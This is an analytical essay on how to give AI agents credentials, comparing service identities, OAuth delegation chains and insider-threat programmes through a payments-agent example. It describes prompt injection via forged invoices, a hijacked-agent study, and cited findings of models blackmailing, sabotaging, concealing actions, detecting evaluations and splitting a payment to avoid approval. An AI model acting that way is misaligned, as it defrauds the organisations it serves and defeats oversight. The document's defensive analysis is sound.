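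The Coalition for Secure AI describes a similar scenario, in which a prompt injection leads an invoice agent to make fraudulent payments under a shared technical account. It tells organisations to eliminate shared accounts in the first phase of their plans. But it allows a "crew" of collaborating agents to share one service identity if special hardware protects the keys. The hardware makes the keys hard to steal, but an auditor would need some other record to tell the crew's members apart.

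### How organisations give agents credentials now

Shared credentials are common. Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* that a quarter of the organisations that answered had agents calling their APIs in production. About three in ten respondents let agents use the same credentials as any other API client, and about four in ten hadn't worked out how to handle agents' credentials and identity. About a third of the companies had given each agent its own identity.

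Better-organised companies were more likely to let agents use ordinary credentials. Among those that called themselves API-first, meaning they design an API before the software around it, 43.2% did so, compared with 23.0% of companies that weren't API-first at all. The API-first companies were also more likely to keep an inventory of their agents and name an owner for each. They run many more agents, which may explain the difference, but Postman's researchers caution that the survey shows only a correlation. Executives and directors were also overrepresented in the API-first group, and they may not know what their teams do from day to day.

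Only 9% of respondents had a procedure for retiring an agent, and fewer than a quarter kept a list of the agents they ran. This weakens the argument that services are easy to stop. An operator can end a process in seconds, but only if somebody knows it is running and which credentials it holds.

Postman has a commercial interest in its advice that every agent have its own identity. Chehab (2026), in *Enterprises*, promotes Passport, a Postman product that controls agents' access to APIs. The reported figures also don't indicate how much access the shared credentials gave. A key that reads a public price list counts the same as one that can pay suppliers. A survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, suggests that the permissions are often too broad. Nearly three-quarters of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, and 81% agreed that prompt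 manipulation could make an agent reveal its credentials. These are opinions, not counts of incidents, but the respondents presumably know their own systems.

NIST had warned on 27 August 2026 that static API keys don't prove identity, because anyone who has the key can call the API, and that they give broad access nobody can narrow for a particular agent. The second point is too sweeping, since some providers let customers restrict a key to certain operations. NIST also noted that people leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent with permission to read files may find them. It recommends short-lived, tightly scoped tokens that only the intended service will accept, and Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a technique that makes a token useless to anyone without the matching private key.

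### When a narrow service account is enough

Much of this criticism concerns broad, shared and permanent credentials, which were bad practice long before agents used them. A narrow account used by a single agent avoids most of it. The Coalition for Secure AI insists that agents are distinct from traditional service accounts, but it accepts short-lived, narrowly scoped service accounts for agents with low capability and low risk, such as those that look up frequently asked questions or answer queries from public information. It still asks the organisation to register such an agent, log its actions and rotate its credentials.

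Treating an agent as a service seems right if it can only read public pages, because a prompt injection may make it give a wrong answer but can't make it pay anyone. hoop.dev applies a similar rule even to what it calls a shared account, which it considers defensible if exactly one workload uses it, its scope is tight and the organisation accepts that the log will show only the account. An agent that runs on a schedule is another good candidate, because no user asked for the run and so no user is missing from the log.

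It is hard to keep such an agent narrow. If a team adds an email tool to the question-answering agent, the agent becomes riskier but keeps the same account. The coalition says that agents should move to stricter controls as their access grows, but this requires someone to notice the growth. The payments agent is well outside the exception. The coalition counts an invoice-processing agent as highly capable, because it plans several steps by itself, and financial operations as high risk. For such an agent, it recommends delegation, continuous checks and human approval in addition to a short-lived identity.

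### The payments agent as a service

In the company's version, SPIRE gives the payments agent a certificate only if it runs from the approved image on the finance department's machines. The agent uses the certificate to obtain separate ten-minute tokens for the invoice store, the supplier records and the payment system, so a token that leaks from the invoice store can't pay anyone. A single payment limit for the agent is as awkward here as it was for the employee-style account. When the agent queues a payment of 4,000 euros, the log records:

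```
agent=spiffe://company/finance/payments-agent attestation=passed
action=queue_payment amount=4000 requested_by=none result=allowed
```

This log entry is stronger evidence that the agent acted than an entry from the clerk's borrowed account would be, because the clerk couldn't have produced it by logging in and typing. Its `requested_by=none` field is accurate if the agent queued the payment during a scheduled overnight run, but if the clerk asked for the payment at noon, the entry omits who requested it.

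## The case for treating an agent as a delegate with OAuth tokens

When a clerk asks an agent to pay a supplier, an OAuth token can show that the request came from the clerk, because it can name both the agent and the clerk whose authority the agent is using. A service account's log can't show this. Companies already use OAuth to let one application act for a person in another, such as when a scheduling app reads someone's calendar. The delegation model extends this to agents. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) compares it to delegation in contract law, where one party hands a duty to another, who performs it for whoever is entitled to the performance. The clerk would hand the agent the duty of paying suppliers, with no more authority than the clerk has.

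### From the clerk's consent to the agent's call

An OAuth grant involves the clerk, the agent, the payment system and an authorisation server, which issues tokens that the payment system accepts. It usually works as follows:

1. The clerk chooses to connect the agent to the payment system. The agent's software sends the clerk's browser to the authorisation server, with the agent's identifier and the scope it wants, such as reading invoices and queueing payments.
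2. The clerk logs in to the server with a password and a phone code, neither of which the agent sees.
3. The server shows the clerk which application is asking and what it wants to do. The clerk agrees.
4. The server sends the browser back to the agent with a one-time code that expires within minutes.
5. The agent's software sends the code directly to the server and proves that it is the application that started the request. It receives an access token and often a refresh token, which it can later exchange for new access tokens.
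6. The agent presents the access token with each call. The payment system checks who issued it, whether it has expired, whether it is meant for this system and whether its scope covers the request. It then applies its own rules about what the clerk may do.

The clerk can withdraw the grant without changing a password. The agent can keep working after the clerk has gone home, because the refresh token doesn't require another login. This helps with long tasks, but the grant can also outlast the task the clerk had in mind.

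### Impersonation and delegation

Agents often need a second token. The one that the clerk approved may work only at the first service the agent calls, while the payment system behind it requires a different one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out how to exchange the first token for the second. The application sends the authorisation server a "subject token", which represents the person it is working for, and gets back a token for a particular system. It can also send an "actor token", which represents the party that will do the work.

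The new token can let the agent impersonate the clerk, in which case the payment system can't tell the two apart. Such a token may allow only a few actions for a few minutes, which makes it safer than a shared password, but the log still records only the clerk. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both parties:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-system",
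  "sub": "clerk",
  "act": { "sub": "payments-agent" },
  "scope": "invoices:read payments:queue",
  "exp": 1796472600
}
```

The `sub` field names the user and the `act` field names the agent acting for that user. The other fields give the issuer, the system that should accept the token, the scope and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The authorisation server signs all of this, so the agent can't replace the clerk's name with the manager's. The payment system can then record:

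```
user=clerk actor=payments-agent action=queue_payment amount=4000 result=allowed
```

A developer can end up with impersonation by accident. The actor token is optional, and a request without one can't produce delegation. Even if the agent sends one, the authorisation server may issue a token that doesn't name both parties, so a company that wants the agent in its logs has to configure the server to include both. The company can also restrict who may act for whom. If it adds a `may_act` field naming the payments agent to the clerk's token, the server can refuse the exchange to any other agent.

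### Effective permission as an intersection

An agent that acts for somebody should be able to do only what several sets of rules all allow. Let U be the set of actions the user may take, A the set the agent may take, S the set the token's scope covers and P the set the organisation's policy allows. The agent's effective permission is their intersection:

**E = U ∩ A ∩ S ∩ P**

Ibrahim and Li follow the same logic in requiring the system to check every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited.

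For payment limits, the intersection is simply the lowest limit. Suppose the company lets the agent queue payments of up to 20,000 euros, whoever it is working for. Company policy lets any agent pay up to 25,000 euros during office hours and 10,000 at other times. The scope `payments:queue` doesn't mention an amount. At noon, the limits are:

| | Acting for the clerk | Acting for the manager |
|---|---|---|
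| User's rights (U) | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Agent's own rights (A) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Token scope (S) | No limit | No limit |
| Organisational policy (P) | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| **Effective permission (E)** | **5,000** | **20,000** |

The agent can pay the manager's 18,000-euro invoice at noon but not at nine in the evening, when company policy lowers the limit to 10,000 euros. If the clerk asks it to pay the 12,000-euro invoice in a single payment, the payment system refuses, although the agent could make the same payment for the manager. An employee-style account or a service account with one fixed limit can't vary what the agent may pay by requester and time of day.

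The intersection also restricts the kinds of action an agent can take. The clerk and the agent may both edit supplier records, but this token's scope doesn't include that. If an invoice contains instructions to send future payments to a new bank account, an agent that holds only this token can't make the change.

This depends on the payment system applying all four sets of rules. Ibrahim and Li note that an OAuth scope limits what an application may do for a user but doesn't define the user's own rights, which the system holding the data must still check. A payment system that checked only the scope would let the clerk's agent make a payment of any size.

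The formula also applies to one request at a time, so three payments of 4,000 euros for a single invoice each fall within the clerk's limit. A policy that adds up all payments for the same invoice would stop the second, but somebody has to write it.

### Why delegation suits agents

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, considers it most important that agents have their own identities. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) reports that private equity firms let AI assistants use partners' credentials to examine possible acquisitions, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. It recommends credentials that link the agent both to its software and to the person or organisation it works for, and regards OAuth's "on-behalf-of" pattern as a starting point. A token with `sub` and `act` fields provides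 most of that link.

South and colleagues proposed a fuller scheme with three tokens in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). One token identifies the user, as in an ordinary OpenID login. Another identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits. The third, a delegation token, refers to both and states what the user has authorised the agent to do. A service that receives the request can check all three and trace the agent's authority back to a person. South and colleagues also suggest that users could describe permissions in ordinary language. Software would translate the description into structured rules that the user can review and an access system can enforce, so the model's understanding of the instruction would not be the only safeguard.

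A large part of the proposal's appeal is that it extends login systems companies already have. When a clerk moves to another department and loses access to the payment system, an agent that acts for the clerk should lose it too, without a separate access review.

Delegation also avoids part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, in which a customer let an agent into an account and the site's owner objected. With OAuth, the company that holds the account normally decides which applications may ask for tokens and what scopes to offer. An agent therefore needs that company's approval as well as the customer's. A company that doesn't want outside agents can refuse them tokens, so delegation wouldn't have given Perplexity's agent access to Amazon's store.

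OAuth is already part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that many agents use to connect to tools and data. An MCP server offers a tool, such as invoice search, and the agent's software connects to it as a client. Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes deployments that may involve several clients, servers and authorisation servers, with databases and other services behind them. The protocol's July 2026 revision requires the client to specify which server a token is for, so a malicious invoice tool can't use its token to pay anyone through a separate payment tool.

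Few servers meet the specification. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers and found that over 40% offered tools without any authentication. It also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

Scheduled work still suits a service identity better. The company could run overnight jobs on a permanent grant from the clerk, but the log would then list payments under the clerk's name that the clerk never requested.

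### When the agent hands work to other agents

The payments agent might ask a matching agent to find out why the invoice is for 3,200 euros when the purchase order was for 2,900. The matching agent finds a scanned delivery note and asks a document agent to read it, though the clerk has probably never heard of either agent.

The permissions should shrink at each step, which security engineers call attenuation:

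- The payments agent may read invoices and delivery notes and queue payments of up to 5,000 euros.
- The matching agent may read this invoice and the delivery notes for this purchase order.
- The document agent may read one delivery note for the next five minutes.

If the delivery note contains a prompt injection, the document agent may follow it, but it has no permission to pay anyone or open another file. The OpenID Foundation warns that agents can instead accumulate permissions as they pass work to one another. For example, if one agent can read email and another can use the finance system, an agent that can impersonate both has access to the email and the finance system.

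Token exchange can record the whole chain by placing one `act` field inside another:

```json
"sub": "clerk",
"act": {
  "sub": "document-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "matching-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "payments-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost name belongs to the agent making the request, and the innermost to the agent that started the chain. Jones and colleagues let the receiving system consider only the token's main fields and the current agent when it decides whether to grant access, so the earlier names are just for information. If the company no longer trusts the matching agent, the document store isn't supposed to refuse the request because that agent appears in the middle of the chain. The authorisation server has to catch the problem earlier, when the matching agent asks for a token to pass on.

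The standard allows the new token to have a narrower scope than the old one but doesn't require it. An agent can also easily request too much access, because a request that names several systems and scopes applies every scope to every system. An agent that needs to read delivery notes in one system and queue a payment in another may therefore be requesting read and write access to both. Jones and colleagues advise restraint, but a separate request for each system would be safer.

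Revoking access is harder than narrowing it. An exchange creates a new token that isn't tied to the old one, and the standard leaves it to each implementation whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one. Suppose every token lasts ten minutes and the clerk withdraws the grant at noon. If the matching agent got its token just before noon, it can work until almost 12:10. Just before that token expires, the agent can exchange it for a new one for the document agent, which can then work until almost 12:20. Each further agent can add nearly ten minutes. An authorisation server can prevent this by never issuing a token that outlives its parent, or by checking the clerk's original grant at every exchange.

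A document store may still accept an agent's cancelled token until it expires, because many systems check only the signature and expiry date. Complete mediation would require the store to check the token with the authorisation server on every request, which would add some delay.

Another solution is the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), in which systems notify each other when a session ends or a credential changes. DeCock (2026), who follows standards for the identity software company Duende, recommends watching CAEP if access ever has to end immediately, in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*. The OpenID Foundation scheduled a vote for early October 2026 on a profile that would make different companies' CAEP systems work together more reliably. Meanwhile, the foundation wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes, but its members have seen production systems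 that keep four-month tokens for agents.

### More precise grants and the state of the standards

A scope such as `payments:queue` covers a payment of 40 euros and one of 40,000. Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as a standard in 2023, let an application describe the permission it wants in more detail:

```json
{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "invoice": "2026-3317",
  "supplier": "S-1042",
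  "amount": 18000,
  "currency": "EUR"
}
```

The manager can approve this payment and no other. The format also makes it easier to detect a split invoice, since three requests for 4,000 euros would all contain the same invoice number. The company still has to decide what the fields mean and make its payment system enforce them.

An early IETF draft uses these detailed permissions to get a person's approval for specific operations. In DeCock's example, an agent is about to transfer $5,000 and has a token that allows it. Under the draft, the bank could refuse the transfer and return a signed description of the exact operation that needs approval. The authorisation server finds the right person to ask and, if that person agrees, issues a token for that operation. The agent can't describe a large payment as a small one, because it can't alter the signed description. At present, "human approval"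 often means that the agent's own software asks the user a question, and the bank has no way to verify the answer.

A Transaction Token is a short-lived signed record of who started a transaction and why. It travels with a request once the request enters the company's systems, and it works only within one organisation. The payment system, for example, may call a fraud checker, which calls the supplier database, and each needs that information. The IETF (2026) asked its OAuth working group for final comments by 10 April. Some replies raised basic matters, such as the issues Dmitry (2026) opened about narrowing a token to a particular piece of software and using tokens across organisations. A further draft, *Txn-Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, 2026), followed in July. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), a separate proposal, adapts the idea to agents, but the working group hasn't adopted it.

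*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes a way to connect applications from different suppliers that share a company's login system. An agent's application could use proof of a clerk's login to get a token for, say, an outside invoicing service. The company's login system would determine whether to allow the connection, so the clerk wouldn't have to approve each one on a separate screen. Administrators could allow or block agents in one place, but the clerk may never learn that the agent has access. In March, Parecki told the IETF that the draft was nearly ready for final comments, and it was on the agenda again in July.

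A related specification, for carrying identity from one organisation to another, is closer to publication. The company's authorisation server issues a short-lived statement about the clerk and the agent, and the bank's server exchanges it for a token that the bank accepts. *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026) recorded in June that the IETF's steering group had approved the specification, which was awaiting publication. Transaction Tokens and the Identity Assertion grant were apparently still drafts when the IETF held its 127th meeting in November 2026.

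That meeting didn't produce an agreed design for agents either. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), a guide by an identity standards consultant, compares three approaches, two of them named AAuth. Dick Hardt's AAuth has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. The third approach describes how existing standards could work together. DeCock had reported in August that, by one count, the OAuth working group faced more than 70 individual drafts.

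Delegation standards still lack some basic features. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications don't provide a consistent way to name the acting agent across different kinds of token. An IETF session in November on auditing agents' delegated actions was exploratory, and its agenda ruled out presentations of solutions. A company can build a good delegation chain within its own systems today, but it can't expect its bank's systems to process every part of it.

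### The theft of Drift's tokens

The best-known failure of delegated tokens was a theft that didn't require misleading an agent. Drift, a chatbot from Salesloft, talked to visitors on companies' websites and saved their details in Salesforce, a customer database. It did this with OAuth tokens for the companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence team reported in August 2025 that attackers had stolen these tokens and used them for at least ten days to copy data from many companies. The attackers searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys that would let them into other systems. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

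Salesloft later said the intruders had entered its code repository and then Drift's cloud environment, where they found the tokens. They didn't need any customer's password or phone code, because the customers had already authenticated when they connected Drift, and the tokens recorded that.

The thieves could use the tokens because a bearer token works for whoever holds it, "a little like cash" (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). OAuth already has ways to tie a token to a private key, including the proof-of-possession technique that NIST recommends, and the IETF discussed another in September 2026. Key-bound tokens would have helped if Drift had kept the keys in protected hardware, but less if the keys had been in the same cloud environment as the tokens. A simpler control worked for Okta, which said the attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce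 account but failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

Even in the Drift theft, tokens had an advantage over employees' passwords. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens at once, and no employee had to change a password. But the tokens had given one supplier long-lived access to hundreds of companies' data, and they could be used from anywhere.

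### A test with a hijacked agent

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) propose a demanding test for delegation. They assume an attacker controls everything the model writes, and ask whether the agent can exceed the authority delegated to it. They consider four attacks: misusing an agent's legitimate authority, stealing a token, gaining extra permissions through prompt injection, and taking over an agent further down the delegation chain.

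Dantuluri and Sundi first built a simple system in which all agents share one broad bearer token and the model decides which actions to allow. All four attacks succeeded against it. They then examined three popular agent toolkits, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none confines a hijacked agent by default. MCP did somewhat better because it limits each token to one server, but it doesn't narrow permissions from agent to agent or record the chain between them. Their methods were uneven, since they ran LangGraph with a scripted agent but inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read MCP's specification.

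The proposed remedy is a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between the agents and their tools. In the payments example, it would start with a token that represents the clerk's grant. When the payments agent passes work to the matching agent, the broker issues a new, short-lived token that covers only that job and works only with the matching agent's workload identity. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without relying on the model and logs the chain of delegation. If the clerk withdraws the grant, the broker rejects every token derived from it.

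The broker blocked all four attacks, withstood 11 further attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked agent could take an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with 8,100 with the shared token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so the delay is no reason to leave the broker out.

The comparison between 1.5 and 8,100 mainly confirms that the program works as designed, because the shared token allowed every action in the simulation and the broker's tokens allowed only the assigned ones. The simulation used no live model, and nobody had to work out which permissions a real task would need. As Dantuluri and Sundi expected, the broker also accepted a stolen token from an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity. They work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. Still, they are right in their main recommendation,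 that the decision to allow an action should be made outside the model. Otherwise, an attacker who can manipulate the model could get it to grant access.

The broker can block only some misuse of legitimate authority. It can stop a hijacked agent from acting outside the delegated task, but if the task allows what the attacker wants, the agent's request passes every check.

### Permission and purpose

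Suppose the clerk asks the payments agent to update the supplier records and pay whatever is due, and grants it a token for both tasks. The agent reads the invoice with the forged request and changes the supplier's bank account. The change falls within the intersection because the clerk and the agent are both allowed to edit supplier records, the token's scope includes such edits and company policy doesn't forbid them. The next payment then goes to the thief. A detailed permission to pay 18,000 euros to supplier S-1042 wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since the amount and the supplier would both be correct. An approval request that showed the new account number might, if the manager recognised that the number was wrong.

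The token proves that the clerk granted the agent access, but not that the clerk wanted this change. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) and *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) both point out a similar limit in identity credentials.

Some of the new proposals would add a task's purpose to the token, and Transaction Tokens can already carry it. The purpose could help an auditor, and a payment system could refuse a request that plainly didn't fit it. But if the agent writes the description, a hijacked agent can write one that fits the forged request. If a busy clerk writes it, they will probably give no more detail than "pay the outstanding invoices", and the forged request was designed to look like part of that job.

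The split invoice is harder still because nobody forged anything. The log entry for each of the three payments would correctly list the clerk as the user and the agent as the actor, even though the clerk never asked the agent to avoid the manager's approval.

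## The case for treating an agent as a potential insider threat

A human clerk could also split a 12,000-euro invoice into three payments without breaking any rule in the access system. Employers have long known that people with valid accounts can harm them, and many run insider-threat programmes to prevent the harm or catch it early. The insider model extends these programmes to AI agents. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and unintended aims, urged the US government to make this extension in a memorandum, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, June 2026).

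### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees. An insider threat is the potential for an insider to use that access or knowledge to harm the organisation, whether through malice, complacency or accident.

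The National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), which helps US government agencies build insider-threat programmes, uses a narrower definition, limited to harm to the security of the United States, for example through espionage or leaks. It also covers harm that insiders do "wittingly or unwittingly". Pistillo and colleagues also cite a 2017 definition from CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, as covering unintentional harm. An employee who clicks a link in a fraudulent email can therefore be an insider threat, and a payments agent that follows an instruction hidden in an invoice has made much the same mistake.

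CISA distinguishes accidents from negligence, in which insiders know the rules and ignore them, and from intentional threats, in which they act for personal gain or out of a grievance. These categories are hard to apply to agents because the difference between negligence and sabotage lies mostly in what a person meant to do. CISA lists ignoring reminders to install security updates as negligence, but failing to follow IT maintenance procedures as a form of sabotage. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that switches off security updates to keep a system running, which could fit either description. The agent would count as an insider threat in both cases if the definition extended to software.

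Martin and Mercer (2025) report in *I'm Sorry Dave* that the UK government's authority on personnel security used to reserve the word "insider" for someone who exploited legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intended to. Since 2023 it has applied the word to anyone who has or had authorised access. Martin and Mercer prefer a definition closer to the old one, in which an insider betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They think this definition works equally well for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

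### What an insider-threat programme does

Executive Order 13587 required US government agencies with access to classified information to set up insider-threat programmes. NITTF's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) helps them meet 26 minimum standards. CISA publishes a separate guide for organisations of any size. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), CISA recommends a group drawn from human resources, IT, physical security, and the legal and privacy teams, since each may know something about an employee that the others don't.

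Suppose a company hires an accounts clerk. It first vets the clerk by checking references and perhaps a criminal record. It then separates duties, so that one employee edits supplier records, another approves payments, and fraud would take two people. Software monitors what the clerk opens, changes and sends, and compares it with a baseline, meaning the usual pattern for that clerk or for colleagues in the same job. A clerk who suddenly downloads the whole customer list would stand out.

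The company also tries to act on warning signs before harm occurs. CISA advises organisations to engage people who seem to be "on the path to a hostile, negligent, or damaging act". For example, a manager who learns that the clerk is angry about a missed promotion might offer help or move the clerk to less sensitive work. When an employee leaves, especially unwillingly, the company removes their access to its buildings and systems and recovers its equipment.

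These measures have less evidence behind them than their long use suggests, and a company that extends its insider-threat programme to agents will carry over the programme's weaknesses. Martin and Mercer call personnel security immature compared with cyber security and say that many of its practices have only a limited empirical basis. CISA's guide cites research in which organisations took an average of 81 days to contain an insider incident.

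### Apollo Research's argument

Pistillo and colleagues reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and actions that can do damage, and argue that AI models now combine them.

Their evidence of access comes from the US military and intelligence agencies. The Department of War runs AI models on classified networks. Its GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff build on it may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. A model can also acquire a special understanding of an organisation, such as where its defences are weak, and CISA counts that understanding as a source of insider risk in its own right. This premise is hard to dispute, and it also holds for the payments agent.

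The other premise is that models can act against an organisation's wishes. Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks or concealed what they had done. They also include ordinary mistakes, such as accidental disclosures, which security officials call spills. They acknowledge that behaviour in adversarial tests doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in deployment. Their argument can still hold, because a government agency monitors everyone with access to its classified networks even though it expects nearly all of them to be loyal. If access and the ability to misuse it are enough to include a person in the programme, they should be enough to include an agent.

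Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing programmes should cover AI models, whose insider risk they call "functionally indistinguishable" from that of people. This goes too far, because the premises show that agents need some programme of this kind, not that the existing measures would work on them. A leaked file does the same damage whoever leaks it, but a measure that deters a person may have no effect on an agent.

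The memorandum's argument is stronger on the wording of current rules, most of which cover only people. Apollo Research cites section 951 of the 2017 defence authorisation act and Department of Defense Instruction 5205.16, which refer to "a person". The manual for contractors who handle classified information defines insiders as "personnel". An agency could follow these texts exactly, monitor every employee on a network and ignore an agent with more access than any of them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that this gap may make AI models a greater risk than staff.

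CISA updated its insider-threat guide on 9 September 2026, for the first time since 2020. The new material warns about employees who poison training data or put sensitive information into unapproved AI tools, and about outsiders who use AI to deceive employees. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that the guide still doesn't cover the insider risk that AI systems themselves create. The following month, CISA, NIST and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue agents, separately from the guide. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes them as running from preparation to reporting.

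Pistillo and colleagues make three recommendations for agencies that give AI models sensitive access:

- Test each model adversarially in conditions that resemble its intended use, to learn both what it can do with its access and what it tends to do.
- Monitor it continuously once it is at work, and report and block misaligned actions promptly.
- Add controls that prevent harm even if the model evades the testing and monitoring, and keep strengthening them.

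Many companies already count agents as insiders. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, which sells security software. Of those surveyed, 78% included AI agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. Companies that had experienced an insider incident attributed an average of 28% of their incidents to AI or autonomous systems, 29% to deliberate abuse by employees and other trusted users, and 43% to carelessness or accidents by those same users. The share for AI depends partly on the definition, since a company that doesn't count agents as insiders would not record the same event as an insider incident.

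### What carries over from people to agents

A background check has no obvious equivalent for an agent. The clerk's work history gives some idea of how the clerk behaves, but the payments agent has no former employers, and a new version of its model may behave differently from the last. Testing can replace part of the vetting, and it can include far more realistic opportunities for fraud than an employer could give a job applicant. A company can give a copy of its agent a thousand fake invoices, some with forged bank details and some just above the clerk's limit, and count how often it does something wrong.

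An agent that passes the test may still be a threat. Apollo Research has warned that models may recognise when someone is evaluating them, which can undermine security assessments. The result also applies only to the version tested, so the company should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model or a colleague adds a tool. Any flaw the test misses will be present in every copy of the agent, whereas one clerk's dishonesty is usually not shared by the others.

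Separation of duties makes as much sense for agents as for people, and the payments agent violates it because it can both edit supplier records and queue payments. The company could divide the work between two agents. Dividing work between people helps because a dishonest clerk has to find a willing colleague, who may refuse and report the request. Two agents built on the same model, however, may read the same forged invoice and make the same mistake without any contact between them. Microsoft also warns that agents may work together to reach their objectives (Firoz, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses*). Giving the second duty to a person, or to a fixed check in the payment system, would be safer.

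A company can monitor agents more fully than staff. In the Trellix survey, the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring, which 46% of respondents named. An agent has no privacy for the law to protect. The company can keep every document it reads, every tool call it makes and any reasoning it writes down, though these records will contain messages from employees and suppliers, who do have privacy rights. Martin and Mercer caution that a model's written reasoning isn't a literal account of how it reached its answer, so a monitor should give more weight to what the agent does than to its explanation.

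Monitoring also has to be faster. Trellix's respondents said they took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, while the coding agent at PocketOS deleted a live database in nine seconds. Some checks therefore have to happen before an action takes effect. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) describes software that assesses each agent's risk and can block it from making changes, require a person to intervene, or shut it down. Microsoft also proposes "Guardian Agents" to supervise other agents. A guardian may notice things that a fixed rule would miss, but if it also reads the forged invoice, the invoice could mislead it too.

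Behavioural baselines need more adjustment. An agent may do the same kind of work thousands of times and leave a complete record, so the company soon has plenty of data. But many of the usual warning signs are useless, because it is normal for an agent to work at three in the morning or open two hundred files in a minute. An agent investigating a 3,200-euro invoice may reasonably search the stock records one day and the buyer's mailbox the next. Even with people, Mika Aalto of the security training company Hoxhunt told SecureWorld, the search is for "needles in boxes of needles", because everyone under observation is an authorised user doing a job. Comparing an agent's actions with its current task instead of its past behaviour would probably help.

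Early intervention works differently for agents because they show no sign of resentment. CISA says that many malicious insiders want to "get even" after a disappointment at work. Martin and Mercer say that AI systems don't act on grievances against their managers. This removes a cause of harm, but also a warning that human resources could have passed on. The company can't rely on fear of dismissal either, because Martin and Mercer note that the link between obeying management and keeping a job isn't obvious to a language model.

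An agent's closest equivalent to an employee's grievance may be a conflict between its target and its limits. The payments agent split its invoice when the clerk's deadline and payment limit conflicted. A company can look for such conflicts in the instructions before the agent acts. It can then change the instructions, narrow the agent's permissions or require approval, without the delicate conversation an unhappy employee would need.

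A company can remove an agent's access in almost the same way as a departing employee's. It has to find every credential the agent could use, including tokens the agent came across by accident or passed to other agents. It also has to decide what counts as a departure. If the supplier replaces the model behind the payments agent, the account and its permissions stay the same, but the change is arguably equivalent to replacing one employee with another.

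### A layer over the other models

The main objection to the insider model as a way to represent agents in an access system is that it doesn't determine which account, token or permissions an agent should receive. It concerns how far to trust a principal that already has access. Suppose two companies both treat their payments agents as potential insiders. One lets its agent use the clerk's account, while the other gives its agent an attested identity and a delegated token that names the clerk. Either way, the companies can test their agents, monitor them and cut them off.

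A defender can accept the objection and present the insider model as a layer over the others. A human clerk has a user account and is also subject to the insider-threat programme, without contradiction. Microsoft combines the two approaches in its products for agents. Abdo, the company's vice president for identity and network access, presents tools for containing agents' risk in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026). SecureWorld likewise describes traditional insider risk and the governance of autonomous systems' identities as problems that overlap only partly.

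The insider model still affects the choice of account. A company that wants to monitor its agents can't let them share employees' accounts, so an administrator who applied the model would reject that arrangement. Separation of duties also rules out some combinations of permissions. If an agent could both change a supplier's bank details and pay that supplier, the administrator would probably ask the company to remove one of those permissions.

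### Whether an insider needs a motive

Calling an agent an "insider" can seem to attribute disloyalty to software, because many people associate the word with spies and embezzlers. Some terms in Pistillo and colleagues, such as "blackmailing" and "intentional lying", encourage this reading. Martin and Mercer are more cautious. They give four examples of possible AI insiders and write that three of them can be explained without supposing that the system intended to deceive as a person would. Apparently calculated deceit may result from an ambiguous prompt or from patterns in the training data.

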